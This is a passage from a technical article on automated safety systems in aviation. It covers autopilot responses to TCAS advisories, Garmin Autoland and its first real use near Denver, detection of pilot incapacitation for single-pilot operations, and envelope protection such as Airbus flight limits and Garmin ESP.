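| As TCAS assumes | 5 s | 0.25 g | 1,500 | 460 ft |
| Late | 10 s | 0.25 g | 1,500 | 335 ft |
| Weak | 5 s | 0.09 g | 730 | 220 ft |
| Excessive | 5 s | 0.22 g | 3,900 | 1,000 ft |
| Autopilot, as simulated | 4 s | 0.25 g | 1,700 | 545 ft |

The weak response reduces separation more than a five-second hesitation does. It leaves much less than the TCAS target of 350 feet at this altitude, although TCAS would probably detect this and strengthen the RA. The excessive response avoids the first aircraft easily, but the climbing aircraft rises 1,000 feet, which is often the spacing between adjacent occupied flight levels.

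The autopilot gains about 85 feet compared with the standard pilot. Only 25 feet of that comes from responding a second sooner. Most of the rest comes from the extra 200 feet per minute of vertical speed that Airbus added to make the display easier to read.

### The SESAR simulations

SESAR's *VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*, completed in 2011, describes computer simulations of what would happen if all airliners with TCAS responded automatically. The researchers generated encounters from a statistical model of European traffic and ran each one with different responses.

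The simulations used two models of a human pilot. In both, about 20 percent of pilots ignore their RAs. Those who respond fly the maneuver exactly as TCAS assumes in the standard model, and with the varying delays and strengths seen in real operations in the typical model. The simulated autopilot responded after three, four, five or seven seconds, with accelerations from 0.15 to 0.30 g. Either half or all of the aircraft had this autopilot.

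The researchers also had to assume how pilots who ignore RAs would treat an automatic system, and this assumption affected the results more than anything else. In one set of runs, those pilots stopped the autopilot from responding, and in the other they let it fly.

The table gives the risk ratio when every aircraft has the automatic response and the response uses 0.25 g. Without the automatic response, the ratio was 0.323 for standard pilots.

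| Autopilot delay | Same pilots still refuse RAs | Every RA flown |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 0.303 | 0.116 |
| 4 s | 0.309 | 0.125 |
| 5 s | 0.330 | 0.155 |
| 7 s | 0.386 | 0.229 |

If the autopilot flies every resolution advisory (RA) with a four-second delay, the remaining collision risk falls by about 60 percent. If the pilots who now ignore RAs keep doing so, it falls by only 4 percent. More than nine tenths of the benefit therefore comes from flying RAs that pilots would have ignored, and the rest from flying the others better.

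Even with their late and clumsy responses, typical pilots had a risk ratio of 0.332, barely worse than the 0.323 of pilots who flew perfectly. This weakens part of Airbus's argument, but precision still has other advantages. The autopilot produced fewer deviations of more than 550 feet than typical pilots did, and gentler maneuvers should mean fewer injuries in the cabin.

The case for automatic response therefore depends on how many pilots who now ignore RAs would leave the autopilot engaged. SESAR rightly points out that the automatic mode flies the maneuver unless the pilot stops it, so pilots who freeze or misread the display, and today would fail to follow the RA, would get the maneuver anyway. Pilots who see another aircraft and trust their own judgment, or who prefer the controller's instruction, might still disconnect. Airbus's 91 percent suggests that most crews do not, but it comes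 from crews of two long-haul types and does not show how those who disconnected then flew the RA.

In simulation, the collision risk was higher with an autopilot than with pilots alone when the autopilot took seven seconds to respond and compliance with RAs did not improve. The autopilot used the same delay for every RA, including strengthened and reversed ones, to which a standard pilot responds in two and a half seconds.

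For this reason, SESAR recommended a delay of no more than four seconds. SESAR's *Link autopilot with ACAS (Airborne Collision Avoidance System)*, a short summary of the exercise, says that automation reduced the delay to four seconds, but this was one of the values the researchers put into the simulation, not a measurement from an aircraft.

A real autopilot starts at once and builds up the force gradually, rather than waiting four seconds and then pulling. In one SESAR example, the acceleration grows by 0.03 g every second. In the 25-second example, an aircraft flown this way reaches 1,500 feet per minute after about seven seconds and ends up about 45 feet higher than one flown by the standard pilot, who waits five seconds and pulls more firmly. The requirement therefore specifies how far the aircraft must have moved and lets manufacturers choose how it gets there.

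SESAR also looked at aircraft too high or heavy to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. TCAS can withhold climb RAs from them, but in the cases SESAR examined, a slow climb was better than none. In one case, an aircraft that climbed at 1,000 feet per minute passed about 330 feet from another that ignored its own RA. With climb RAs blocked, the two aircraft passed at the same altitude. SESAR therefore wants the autopilot to keep following an RA even when it cannot reach the target speed.

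### Later advisories for a faster response

An autopilot that responds sooner could also let TCAS issue RAs later, for the same reason that an automatic brake can act later than a warning. SESAR tested this by issuing RAs three seconds later and having the autopilot respond after two seconds. With all aircraft equipped and every RA flown, the collision risk was still about 60 percent lower than with pilots alone. The number of aircraft that received RAs fell by 7 percent, and complicated sequences of changing RAs fell by 41 percent.

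The later timing did worse in some encounters. In one simulation, the existing timing produced a descent and 1,200 feet of separation. With the later timing, TCAS acted three seconds later, when the geometry had changed, and chose a climb through the other aircraft's altitude. The other aircraft then also began to climb, and the two passed 50 feet apart. SESAR considered this a rare problem, because the later timing reduced the number of such crossing maneuvers overall.

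More generally, later RAs leave less time for a pilot who has to fly by hand. In the earlier example, a pilot can wait about nine and a half seconds and still achieve TCAS's target of 350 feet. If the RA comes three seconds later, the pilot can wait only six and a half. The change would therefore make crews more dependent on the automation, and aircraft without it would need to keep the old timing.

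### Preventing the advisory

Airbus also has a function that avoids the need for many RAs. It targets the nuisance RAs that occur just before an aircraft levels off 1,000 feet from another. Level-off RAs made up 64 percent of initial RAs in EUROCONTROL's data.

*The Airbus TCAS Alert Prevention (TCAP)* (Botargues, 2012) gives an example in which an A320 is climbing at 2,800 feet per minute toward 13,000 feet while an A340 descends at 2,200 feet per minute toward 14,000. Both crews are flying correctly. The RAs come when the aircraft are at about 12,300 and 14,700 feet, 2,400 feet apart vertically and closing at 5,000 feet per minute. They would reach the same altitude in 29 seconds if neither leveled off. *Softening Level-Offs* (Rosenkrans, 2011) gives the RA threshold at these altitudes as 30 seconds.

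Aviation authorities recommend that pilots prevent such RAs by slowing their climb or descent near the assigned altitude, but Botargues writes that pilots rarely do. TCAP makes the flight guidance computer reduce the vertical speed automatically when a traffic advisory occurs as the aircraft approaches its selected altitude, typically to between 1,200 and 1,500 feet per minute near the end of the climb or descent. It works if either the autopilot or the flight director is on, though with only the flight director on, the pilot must follow its bars.

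In SESAR's simulations, TCAP prevented more than 95 percent of these level-off RAs and roughly halved the total number of RAs for an aircraft that had it. SESAR's *Altitude capture laws improving compatibility with ACAS* reports a similar result, with level-off RAs reduced by a factor of 30. Only one of the two aircraft needs TCAP for both to benefit. When TCAP activates, leveling off takes only about 40 seconds longer on average. If the controller has asked for a particular vertical speed, the crew may have to stop TCAP from changing it.

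TCAP intervenes much earlier than Auto GCAS, but there is less need for it to wait because it only changes how quickly the aircraft approaches an altitude the crew has already chosen, which does not overrule them. Airbus fits both TCAP and AP/FD TCAS to all new aircraft. Unlike AP/FD TCAS, TCAP involves no avoidance maneuver that the crew must monitor or report.

### When both aircraft respond automatically

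With AP/FD TCAS, the autopilot flies the maneuver, but TCAS determines whether to climb or descend, as it does when a pilot flies by hand. This addresses the objection that automatic avoidance might make two aircraft both climb, or both descend, and collide.

Usually one aircraft detects the threat slightly before the other. Its TCAS selects a direction and sends the other aircraft a restriction such as "do not pass above". The second TCAS then has to choose the opposite direction. Both repeat these messages at least once a second for as long as the RA lasts. EUROCONTROL points out that "coordination" is a slightly misleading word, because the two systems do not negotiate.

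If both aircraft select the same direction at the same moment, their unique transponder addresses break the tie. The aircraft with the lower address keeps its choice, and the other reverses, normally within a second or so. A human pilot would not usually have moved the controls by then. An autopilot might already have started the wrong way, but the error would be tiny. In SESAR's example of a gradual response, the aircraft would be climbing or descending at only half a foot per second after one second.

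Automatic response should make coordination more reliable, since coordination fails when a pilot does not fly the agreed maneuver. Automatic response is weaker when the other aircraft does not coordinate, which may happen because it has a transponder but no TCAS, or because its crew flies against its RA. TCAS can reverse an RA when this happens, and an autopilot can follow the reversal quickly, but neither can control what the other aircraft does.

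### Fighters that avoid each other

The problem is harder for military aircraft because they fly close together on purpose. In a standard formation, every aircraft stays within one nautical mile and 100 feet vertically of the leader. EUROCONTROL says that only the leader should have its transponder on, so TCAS cannot protect aircraft in a formation from each other.

The Air Force Research Laboratory and its partners developed the companion system with nine escape maneuvers, the Automatic Air Collision Avoidance System (Auto ACAS), for fighters. Aircraft that carry it share information over a data link, so each can account for the others when it selects an escape. Some pilots have doubts about such a system because close passes are a normal part of air combat.

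Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, explains that the team has combined Auto ACAS with Auto GCAS to form the Automatic Integrated Collision Avoidance System (Auto ICAS), which is meant to prevent collisions with both the ground and other aircraft. If they were separate, the two systems could give conflicting commands, for instance if the safest way to avoid another fighter led toward a hillside.

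Airliners handle this conflict by giving terrain warnings priority over RAs. That works when a crew can still look out for the other aircraft. A fighter near the ground may need one maneuver that avoids both the ground and the other aircraft.

### Drones and helicopters

Automatic response makes the most sense when there is no pilot on board. A remote pilot sees the situation on a screen and sends commands over a radio link, which adds delay and can fail. The ACAS X family, developed under the FAA as a successor to TCAS, includes versions designed for remotely piloted aircraft.

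ACAS Xu is for larger uncrewed aircraft. It can command a turn, a climb or descent, or both together. Automatic response is optional, and the standards include a way for the remote pilot to override it. EUROCONTROL says that detect-and-avoid systems, which replace the eyes of a pilot on board, act automatically if the remote pilot does not respond to a collision alert.

Automatic response is the norm in ACAS sXu, which is for small drones. Its designers assumed that the drone would maneuver automatically within one second, compared with five to ten seconds for a remote pilot's first response. Unlike an airliner's system, it puts avoiding other aircraft ahead of avoiding terrain and obstacles. This makes sense because, for a small drone with nobody on board, hitting a hill is much less serious than hitting an airliner.

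The objection about compatible maneuvers is stronger for drones. ACAS sXu does not coordinate with TCAS. The drones it is meant for carry no transponder, so an airliner's TCAS cannot detect or respond to them. This prevents conflicting RAs, but the drone must do all the avoiding. Some manufacturers also sell drone systems with their own logic, whose maneuvers may not be compatible with those of TCAS or ACAS X. In April 2025, neither ACAS Xu nor ACAS sXu had approval for use in European airspace.

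ACAS Xr, the version for helicopters, has had some flight testing. Rorie and Smith, in *Detect and Avoid and Collision Avoidance Flight Test Results with ACAS Xr*, describe tests that NASA completed in October 2023 over Long Island Sound. A research helicopter with ACAS Xr met a second helicopter in 33 planned encounters, about a dozen of which called for an automatic response. Software turned each RA into a flight path within a second. The pilot could stop the maneuver by pressing a button or moving the controls.

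The pilots never overrode an RA, and they were largely positive about the automatic response. Once, the helicopter kept turning after ACAS Xr had withdrawn the command to turn. The pilot noticed and reported it, and the engineers quickly identified a fix.

The pilots were less happy with some of the maneuvers that ACAS Xr chose. One RA turned the helicopter 122 degrees, in the same direction as the other aircraft was flying. In two other encounters, the advice changed from climb to level off and back to climb within seconds, which made the system seem unreliable to the pilots. The quality of the advice matters more when automation carries it out, because no pilot filters it first.

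The pilots in the flight tests never overrode the system, but this is weak evidence that ordinary pilots would accept it. Those in the tests were test pilots who could see the other helicopter and knew the encounter was planned. In an earlier simulator study, pilots failed to comply with as many as 40 percent of RAs under some conditions, most often because they were close to terrain. The flight tests stayed above 1,500 feet over water, so the test pilots never had that reason to override the system.

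## Taking over when the crew cannot fly

Most objections to automatic maneuvers assume a pilot who could fly and might have chosen differently. They are much weaker when nobody on board can fly, because an automatic system can then hardly make things worse. Phil Straub, an executive vice president at the avionics maker Garmin, described such a situation to The Air Current as "post-catastrophic", because the flight will probably end in a crash anyway.

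A system that takes over when the crew cannot fly must first determine that they are incapacitated. Auto GCAS doesn't need to do this because it responds to the aircraft's path, whether or not the pilot is conscious. But when an aircraft is cruising straight and level, its path doesn't show whether the crew is conscious. Current systems therefore wait for the pilot to respond and treat a continued lack of response as incapacity.

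### Helios Airways 522

On August 14, 2005, a Helios Airways airliner took off from Larnaca, Cyprus. Airbus' *Safety Innovation #9* (2023) recounts that the pressurization failed within minutes and that the crew did not detect it. As the aircraft climbed above 30,000 feet, the people on board lost consciousness from lack of oxygen. The autopilot flew on until the fuel ran out, and the aircraft crashed north of Athens, killing all 121 people.

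Airliners normally rely on the second pilot when the first becomes incapacitated, but here the thin air affected both. In *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, a study for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), Roelen, Simons and colleagues (2024) suggest that two-pilot crews prevent most accidents caused by pilot incapacitation. The known exceptions are pilot suicides and cases in which one cause disabled both pilots.

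### Automatic emergency descent

At 35,000 feet, a person without an oxygen mask can act usefully for only about 15 to 30 seconds after a rapid loss of pressure. The crew must put on masks and then descend to an altitude where people can breathe without them, usually 10,000 to 14,000 feet.

Airbus introduced an automatic emergency descent on the A350-1000 in 2018. When cabin pressure falls below a set limit, the system alerts the crew. If they do not react within 15 seconds, the autopilot starts the descent (Airbus, 2018). The system also avoids high terrain on the way down. A conscious crew can also start the automatic descent by pressing a button and extending the speed brakes, which leaves them more time to put on their masks and use the radio.

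According to FlightGlobal, an early plan for the A350 that Airbus outlined to the international pilots' federation had a similar countdown, which the crew could stop by canceling the warning or taking control. *Automatic Emergency Descent System*, a general description, adds a sidestep before the descent and a possible message to the ground. The sidestep makes sense on a busy airway, where other aircraft may be directly below. Dassault and Garmin have comparable functions for business aircraft.

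A pilot without an oxygen mask at 35,000 feet can be relied on to act for about 15 seconds, the length of the countdown. Anyone who has not found a mask by then may be unable to start the descent. At 6,000 feet per minute, for example, the aircraft would take a little over four minutes to reach 10,000 feet, so pilots without masks would probably be unconscious for part of the way down.

Automation could also help a crew that is conscious but doubts the warning. The Australian accident investigator ATSB describes a flight on which a faulty pressure controller displayed data that contradicted a genuine cabin altitude warning. The pilots looked for evidence to confirm the warning, which delayed their use of oxygen and the descent. Airbus later required crews to act on this warning even without confirming data. An automatic descent would not have waited for confirmation, but it might not have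 started if it had taken its pressure reading from the faulty controller.

An automatic descent gives a crew short of oxygen a chance to recover in thicker air, but it does not land the aircraft or help a pilot who has had a heart attack.

### Garmin Autoland, from activation to engine stop

Garmin Autoland flies the aircraft all the way to a runway. It was inspired by a 1999 accident in which a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart lost pressure and flew on for hours with an unresponsive crew. The system was first certified in 2020, and by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft had it, according to *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026). They include piston aircraft, turboprops and small jets. In AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshapes Light Aircraft Market* (2026), Garmin says demand is greatest for small aircraft flown by one pilot.

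A pilot or passenger can start Autoland with a guarded switch framed in red. It can also start by itself:

- After a loss of cabin pressure, Garmin's Emergency Descent Mode takes the aircraft down. The system then checks whether the pilot responds, and Autoland starts if there is no input.
- If the pilot keeps fighting Garmin's stability protection, as a disoriented pilot might in cloud, the autopilot levels the aircraft. If the pilot leaves it in that mode for a time, Autoland starts, as AOPA's *Hands Off* describes.
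- If the pilot touches nothing for a certain time, the displays show the question "Are you alert?" and chimes sound repeatedly. The automatic sequence begins if nobody responds. Business Jet Traveler's *Garmin Autoland* notes that the waiting time is shorter at higher altitudes, where lack of oxygen is a greater danger.

The autopilot and automatic throttle first hold the wings level and the speed steady, or climb if terrain is close. Meanwhile the software selects an airport. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, which describes the versions certified in 2020, lists weather, wind and runway length among the factors. The software selects only airports with a published approach based on satellite or area navigation, and gives priority to those with a control tower.

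The system sets the transponder to 7700, the general emergency code, and broadcasts a Mayday call on the pilot's last frequency and on 121.5 megahertz, the international emergency frequency. It then pauses for 25 seconds so that controllers can move other traffic. Next, it broadcasts a second message that gives "pilot incapacitation" as the reason and announces the airport, the runway and the minutes to landing. The aircraft turns toward the airport only after this message. Within 12 miles of the airport, the system also broadcasts on the airport's local frequency.

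The cabin displays change from flight instruments to a map and simple explanations for passengers. Passengers also hear announcements of each maneuver and can press a button to talk to controllers. Straub said his engineers worried about "frantic passengers" reaching for the wrong control, so they designed the screens to keep people's hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button.

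If the aircraft arrives too high or too fast, it circles in a holding pattern. It lowers the landing gear and flaps, lands, brakes to a stop along the centerline, and shuts down the engines so that people can get out safely. It stays on the runway, and radio messages warn other pilots that it is there.

A pilot who recovers can cancel Autoland with one press of the autopilot key or the disconnect button on the controls. The display then shows how to restart it, in case a passenger canceled it by mistake.

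The 2020 versions had serious limits. They could not detect and avoid other aircraft, and Autoland had no link to TCAS. They did not check for notices of closed runways or follow controllers' instructions. They could land against the flow of traffic, and if the satellite signal failed, the aircraft flew straight ahead until the signal returned. Controllers therefore have to clear other aircraft out of the way. EASA's *Emergency Autoland* urges air traffic organizations to plan for this in advance, and IFATCA's *ATM Consideration* (2026) asks who is responsible for the flight path once decisions move from the controller to the aircraft.

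### The landing near Denver

The first complete use of Autoland in a real emergency came on December 20, 2025. A twin-engine King Air B200 with two pilots and no passengers had left Aspen, Colorado, and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it suddenly lost cabin pressure. The emergency descent and Autoland engaged automatically. The aircraft flew to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver, made a wide circle and landed safely.

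Its radio messages reported "pilot incapacitation". According to ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), the FAA said the pilot had lost communication with controllers. But both pilots were conscious. Their employer, Buffalo River Aviation, said they had put on their oxygen masks immediately and decided to leave the system engaged.

AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) gives the company's reasons. The aircraft was in cloud and ice over mountains, and the pilots did not know why the pressure had failed. The company called the system "binary (all-or-nothing)", meaning that the pilots could not keep some of its functions and take over the rest. The company said the pilots watched the system throughout and were ready to fly by hand.

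Another pilot in the area heard a crew member report the loss of pressure over the emergency frequency, speaking through what sounded like an oxygen mask. According to a recording that The Air Current cites, the crew could transmit only on that frequency while Autoland was active. The tower controller treated the aircraft as having no radio and closed the airport to other traffic.

The system announced that the pilots were incapacitated while they were awake, breathing oxygen and talking on the radio. It had not malfunctioned. It checks for particular inputs, so it cannot distinguish a pilot who deliberately leaves the controls alone from one who has fainted. Because the crew was able to fly, this looks like a nuisance activation by the standard used for other automatic maneuvers, but the crew found it useful, which complicates that label.

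The crew's decision to let Autoland continue is defensible. People short of oxygen often fail to notice that their judgment is getting worse, so a pilot who has just lost cabin pressure and feels fit to fly has some reason to distrust that feeling. Autoland also spared the crew from choosing an airport and flying an instrument approach while they dealt with the pressure failure.

Garmin and the FAA certified Autoland for emergencies in which nobody can fly the aircraft. Automatic landing systems on airliners need two or three independent copies of key equipment, and airliner designers aim for no more than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Garmin argued that these requirements would make the system impractical for small aircraft, and regulators accepted a lower standard because they assumed that no pilot could take over. Garmin has not disclosed which requirements the regulators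 relaxed.

The assumption that the crew cannot fly matters because automatic landing could add risk if they can. Suppose, for illustration, that one automatic landing in a thousand ended in a crash. If the only pilot were unconscious, the system would raise the passengers' chance of survival from almost nothing to 99.9 percent. But two healthy pilots might crash much less often than the automatic system in such emergencies, and replacing them with it would then make their passengers less safe.

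The King Air's flight manual limits Autoland to emergencies "resulting from pilot incapacitation", although the FAA says a partly incapacitated pilot may also use it. King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation* describes it as a tool for other emergencies too. The manual gives little help to a pilot who is monitoring the system. For example, it does not mention that Autoland cannot abandon a landing and try again. Both Garmin and the FAA said they would study the event, and the FAA said changes to training and procedures might follow.

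In October 2026, Daleo still reported only one real activation of Autoland. No one has yet documented a case in which it landed an aircraft whose pilot was unconscious. This is unsurprising because sudden incapacitation is rare. For professional pilots aged 55 to 64, Roelen and colleagues cite estimates of 0.06 to 1 sudden, complete incapacitation per million flight hours. If 2,500 aircraft each fly 200 hours a year, the fleet would have one case every two years at the higher rate and one every 33 years at the lower. Private pilots do not have to pass the same medical examinations, so their rate may be higher.

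### One pilot in the cockpit of an airliner

Airbus has tested similar functions for airliners in a demonstrator called DragonFly. Its research subsidiary, Airbus UpNext, flew the system on an A350-1000 test aircraft and announced the tests in January 2023. They included automatic diversion from cruise, automatic landing and taxiing assistance. Many airliners can already land automatically, but the crew has to choose an airport with suitable equipment and set up the approach. DragonFly was meant to handle the diversion as well. It was a research project, and airlines cannot rely on it today.

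Such functions would matter more if airliners flew with fewer pilots. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot sleep during the cruise on long flights while the other flies alone, for perhaps two to two and a half hours at a time. If the pilot at the controls collapsed, an automatic system would have to detect this, wake the other pilot and keep the aircraft safe until that pilot could take over.

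Roelen and colleagues list what the aircraft would have to do by itself in the meantime. It would need an automatic emergency descent, an autopilot that flies RAs and an automatic response to fire. On routes over very high mountains, such as the Himalayas, it would also need a form of Auto GCAS, because an engine failure could force it down toward the terrain. Several of these functions exist separately, but some are not yet available on airliners.

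It would also have to match the second pilot's ability to notice that something is wrong. In a 1971 simulator study, one pilot pretended to be subtly incapacitated, and colleagues took 30 seconds to four minutes to notice, or 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, use this average as the standard for an automatic detector. They found existing systems slower and less accurate.

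A colleague can see closed eyes or pale skin, and can ask about an action that makes no sense. Sensors can detect only some of these signs. A wristband can measure the pulse but loses accuracy when the arm moves. Cameras can track the eyelids, though sunglasses and changing light interfere. Brain activity is a more direct sign of consciousness, but pilots are unlikely to accept electrodes on their heads. European privacy law may also prevent airlines from collecting any medical data.

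Another approach is to monitor how pilots use the controls. Boeing has a crew alertness monitor that displays a message after a set time without switch presses or radio calls. Airbus developed a similar device in the early 2000s. A study of 28 flights found that pilot inputs alone were not enough to assess fatigue reliably. In cruise, a healthy pilot may have no reason to touch the controls for a long time.

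Airlines could instead send a member of the cabin crew to check on the pilot, perhaps every 15 minutes. These checks would reveal a collapse, but possibly many minutes after it happened, and a brief visit might miss subtler problems. Cargo flights usually have no cabin crew.

The resting pilot adds another delay, because grogginess after waking, known as sleep inertia, can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin lost pressure at 35,000 feet, the sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake up, understand the alarm and put on a mask. Zon and Roelen doubt that this is feasible.

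The researchers concluded that one-pilot cruise could not currently be shown to be as safe as flying with two pilots. The main reasons included pilot incapacity, sleep inertia and the loss of a colleague who checks the pilot's decisions. Manufacturers had not shared details of their planned systems, so better detectors may exist than the ones the researchers could assess. EASA said it needed more research and new technology before it could recommend single-pilot operations on large airliners, according to AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025).

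### Needless takeover or missed incapacity

Because incapacity is so rare, even a fairly accurate detector would raise far more false alarms than true ones. If a pilot collapsed once in a million flight hours and the detector raised a false alarm once in a thousand hours, there would be a thousand false alarms for each real collapse.

Asking the pilot a question such as "Are you alert?" before taking over prevents most needless takeovers. If healthy pilots fail to answer only once in a thousand times, the thousand false alarms for each real one lead to a single needless takeover. Answering takes a fit pilot a few seconds, and if the pilot is unconscious, the system takes over. The calculation assumes that the pilot can hear or see the question and has a hand free to answer it.

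How long the system waits for the pilot to respond should depend on the danger. After a loss of cabin pressure at high altitude, a long countdown could use up the pilot's last seconds of useful consciousness. If the pilot collapses while the autopilot is flying normally and the cabin is still pressurized, another minute of chimes does little harm to the flight, although the delay may harm the pilot.

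Failing to take over is also likely to do more harm than taking over needlessly. A needless descent can disturb traffic below, and a needless Autoland closes a runway and distracts controllers from other flights. Both can become dangerous, but a conscious pilot can stop them with one action. If the system fails to detect that the only pilot has collapsed, everyone on board will probably die. This favors a system that acts readily, as long as it is easy to cancel and does not create new dangers before the pilot can react.

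That reasoning works best for complete incapacity. Many pilots become partly incapacitated, through fatigue, illness or lack of oxygen, and can still press a button. Roelen and colleagues surveyed 6,300 pilots, mostly in Europe, who mentioned fatigue more often than any other kind of incapacity or impairment. On average, respondents reported taking control from a subtly incapacitated colleague about once every 1,700 flight hours and from a totally incapacitated one about once every 10,000.

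These rates are probably too high. The second is at least a hundred times the estimates for sudden medical incapacity, and one respondent's answers implied a totally incapacitated colleague every 30 flight hours. The pilots who chose to answer may also have had more such experiences than most, and some counted colleagues who had fallen asleep. But even if subtle incapacity is ten times rarer than reported, it is still far more common than sudden collapse.

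How strict a detection requirement is depends on how often incapacity occurs. Roelen and colleagues suggest that, by the usual certification logic, a failure to detect incapacity should happen no more than about once in 100,000 flight hours. If this limit refers to undetected cases, a detector that missed every sudden collapse could still meet it, because such collapses happen at most about once in a million hours. To meet it for subtle incapacity at the rate the pilots reported, a detector would have to catch more than 98 percent of cases.

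Many trains have a dead man's switch, which the driver must operate regularly or the brakes come on. Some drivers learn to do this almost automatically, without being fully alert. In the 2003 Waterfall accident in Australia, the driver was incapacitated but the foot pedal stayed pressed. Pilots could likewise dismiss an "Are you alert?" message out of habit, or while short of oxygen. A harder test, such as typing a short code, would catch more impaired pilots, but healthy pilots who are busy would also fail it more often.

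## Limiting the pilot's inputs instead of taking over

A tired or disoriented pilot can often still fly with some help. Envelope protection helps by resisting or limiting dangerous inputs. It works the same way whether or not the pilot is impaired, so it doesn't need to detect incapacity. The envelope is the range of speed, bank, pitch and load within which an aircraft stays controllable and structurally intact. Airbus (2023) presents the protection as a defense against loss of control in flight, long a leading cause of accidents.

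This kind of shared control avoids the abrupt change of command in Auto GCAS or Autoland because the pilot never stops flying. The system works without information about where the pilot wants to go, and it can act early because slight resistance on the stick barely hinders an alert pilot. But a pilot can stay well within the limits on bank and speed and still fly into a mountain.

### Firm limits and limits that give way

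Modern Airbus airliners are fly-by-wire, so computers translate the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces. When everything works, the computers follow rules called normal law, which stop the pilot from exceeding set limits, such as a load of 2.5 g.

Airways sums up Boeing's approach, which first appeared on the 777, as "command, don't constrain". The pilot feels resistance near the edge of the flight envelope and gets visual and audible alerts, but can override the resistance in an emergency.

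Firm limits help a pilot who suddenly sees a hill ahead. The pilot can pull the stick all the way back, and the computers deliver the hardest pull-up they allow. With yielding limits, the pilot has to judge how hard to pull, and may pull too gently or stall the aircraft.

Critics reply that an aircraft can survive more than the computers allow. Aviation Today (1999) quotes Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who evaluated aircraft for the Air Line Pilots Association. Rogers accepted that loads above 3.8 g might damage the structure, but said the structure is "more severely compromised by terrain impact". Pilots who share this view cite the crew of a China Airlines 747, who pulled well over 2.5 g after the aircraft went out of control over the Pacific in 1985.

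A simple calculation shows when the extra load would help. The hardest pull a wing can produce before it stalls is

*n* = (*V*/*V*ₛ)²

where *V* is the speed and *V*ₛ is the stall speed in level flight. If the stall speed is 150 knots, the aircraft cannot reach 2.5 g below about 237 knots, or 5 g below about 335. At approach speeds, therefore, a higher load limit would make no difference.

At 350 knots in a 20-degree dive, the formula used earlier for the F-16's recovery gives a height loss of about 130 meters at 2.5 g and 50 meters at 5 g. Pulling twice as hard therefore saves about 80 meters, roughly as much as reacting 1.3 seconds sooner. Rogers's argument is sound, but it applies only to a fast aircraft that would miss the ground by less than 80 meters, and only if the structure holds.

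The difference between the two manufacturers is partly historical. Boeing wanted its fly-by-wire aircraft to handle like its older ones with mechanical controls. Both companies have since kept their original approaches so that newer types handle like the earlier ones.

Firm limits also depend on working equipment. After some malfunctions, an Airbus changes from normal law to alternate law, which has fewer protections. The pilot then has to keep the limits in mind while the crew is already dealing with a failure. According to Airbus (2023), improvements since 2020 have made more alerts and protections available in alternate law.

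### Garmin ESP in light aircraft

Most light aircraft have mechanical controls, with no computer between the pilot's hands and the control surfaces. Garmin's Electronic Stability and Protection (ESP) uses the autopilot's servos, the motors that move the controls, to push back while the pilot flies by hand. Plane & Pilot's *How Safe Is Light Plane Envelope Protection?* traces the idea to a Mooney system of the 1960s and describes similar products from S-TEC and Avidyne.

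Suppose a pilot banks too steeply while turning toward the runway. At 45 degrees of bank, ESP starts to push the controls in the direction that reduces the bank. It pushes harder as the bank increases and stops once the bank is down to 30 degrees. The gap between the two angles keeps the system from switching on and off repeatedly around 45 degrees.

ESP's force is modest. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a Cessna Caravan accident gives a typical maximum of 15 pounds. ESP starts at half its full force so that the pilot notices it.

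The pitch thresholds depend on the aircraft. The table compares the Caravan with the King Air 300 series, for which Garmin publishes the figures. Garmin gives nearly the same pitch ranges for Cessna's piston singles as for the King Air.

| ESP action | Bank, both types | Caravan, nose up / down | King Air 300, nose up / down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts to push | 45° | 19° / 20° | 20° / 17° |
| Reaches full force | 60° | 24° / 25° | 25° / 22° |
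| Stops on the way back | 30° | 17° / 18° | 15° / 12° |
| Cuts out | 75° | 50° / 50° | 50° / 50° |

ESP also raises the nose when the aircraft flies too fast. In some aircraft it pushes the nose down when the stall warning system detects an imminent stall, but the Caravan lacks this low-speed protection. ESP generally does not act below 200 feet above the ground, where it could interfere with takeoff and landing.

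If ESP is active for more than 10 seconds in a 20-second period, the autopilot engages in level mode and returns the aircraft to level flight. A voice announces "Engaging autopilot". In a version for experimental aircraft, the delay is 15 seconds and the pilot can also choose the limits (General Aviation News, 2015).

The pilot can always overpower the servos or hold down the autopilot disconnect button to interrupt ESP. According to Garmin's guide to the GFC 600 autopilot, holding the button for five seconds disables ESP until the pilot turns on the autopilot or flight director, or restarts the control unit.

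AOPA's *Avionics* describes a demonstration flight in a Cirrus SR22. The writer deliberately banked too steeply, and ESP returned the aircraft to 30 degrees each time. He estimated the force at 10 pounds at 45 degrees of bank and 20 pounds at 60. He looked for situations in which he would have to fight the system for control but found none.

Garmin's test pilot then let go of the controls at high power with the aircraft trimmed unevenly. ESP stopped the roll at 45 degrees and reduced it to 30. When the speed reached 185 knots, ESP raised the nose. With only these corrections, the aircraft circled, alternately climbing and descending, until the autopilot engaged after 20 seconds and leveled it.

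### Two accidents and a missing statistic

In June 2021, a student and an instructor took off from Truckee, California, in a Cirrus SR20 with ESP. According to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on the accident, the aircraft climbed to about 500 feet above the ground and stalled in a turn. The instructor deployed the aircraft's parachute too low, and the crash killed him and seriously injured the student.

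The recorder shows the bank increasing from 36 to 81 degrees in three seconds, an average of 15 degrees per second. At that rate, an aircraft takes two seconds to go from 45 degrees, where ESP starts, to 75, where it cuts out, which matches the two seconds of ESP activity on the recorder. The recording ended about seven seconds after ESP first acted, so even a ten-second wait for level mode would have been too long.

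The Caravan accident near Snohomish, Washington, in November 2022 killed all four people on board. During a test flight, the pilot deliberately stalled the aircraft in a 30-degree bank. It rolled to 120 degrees, dropped its nose to 60 degrees below the horizon, gained too much speed and broke up. The NTSB attributed the accident to the pilot's improper recovery.

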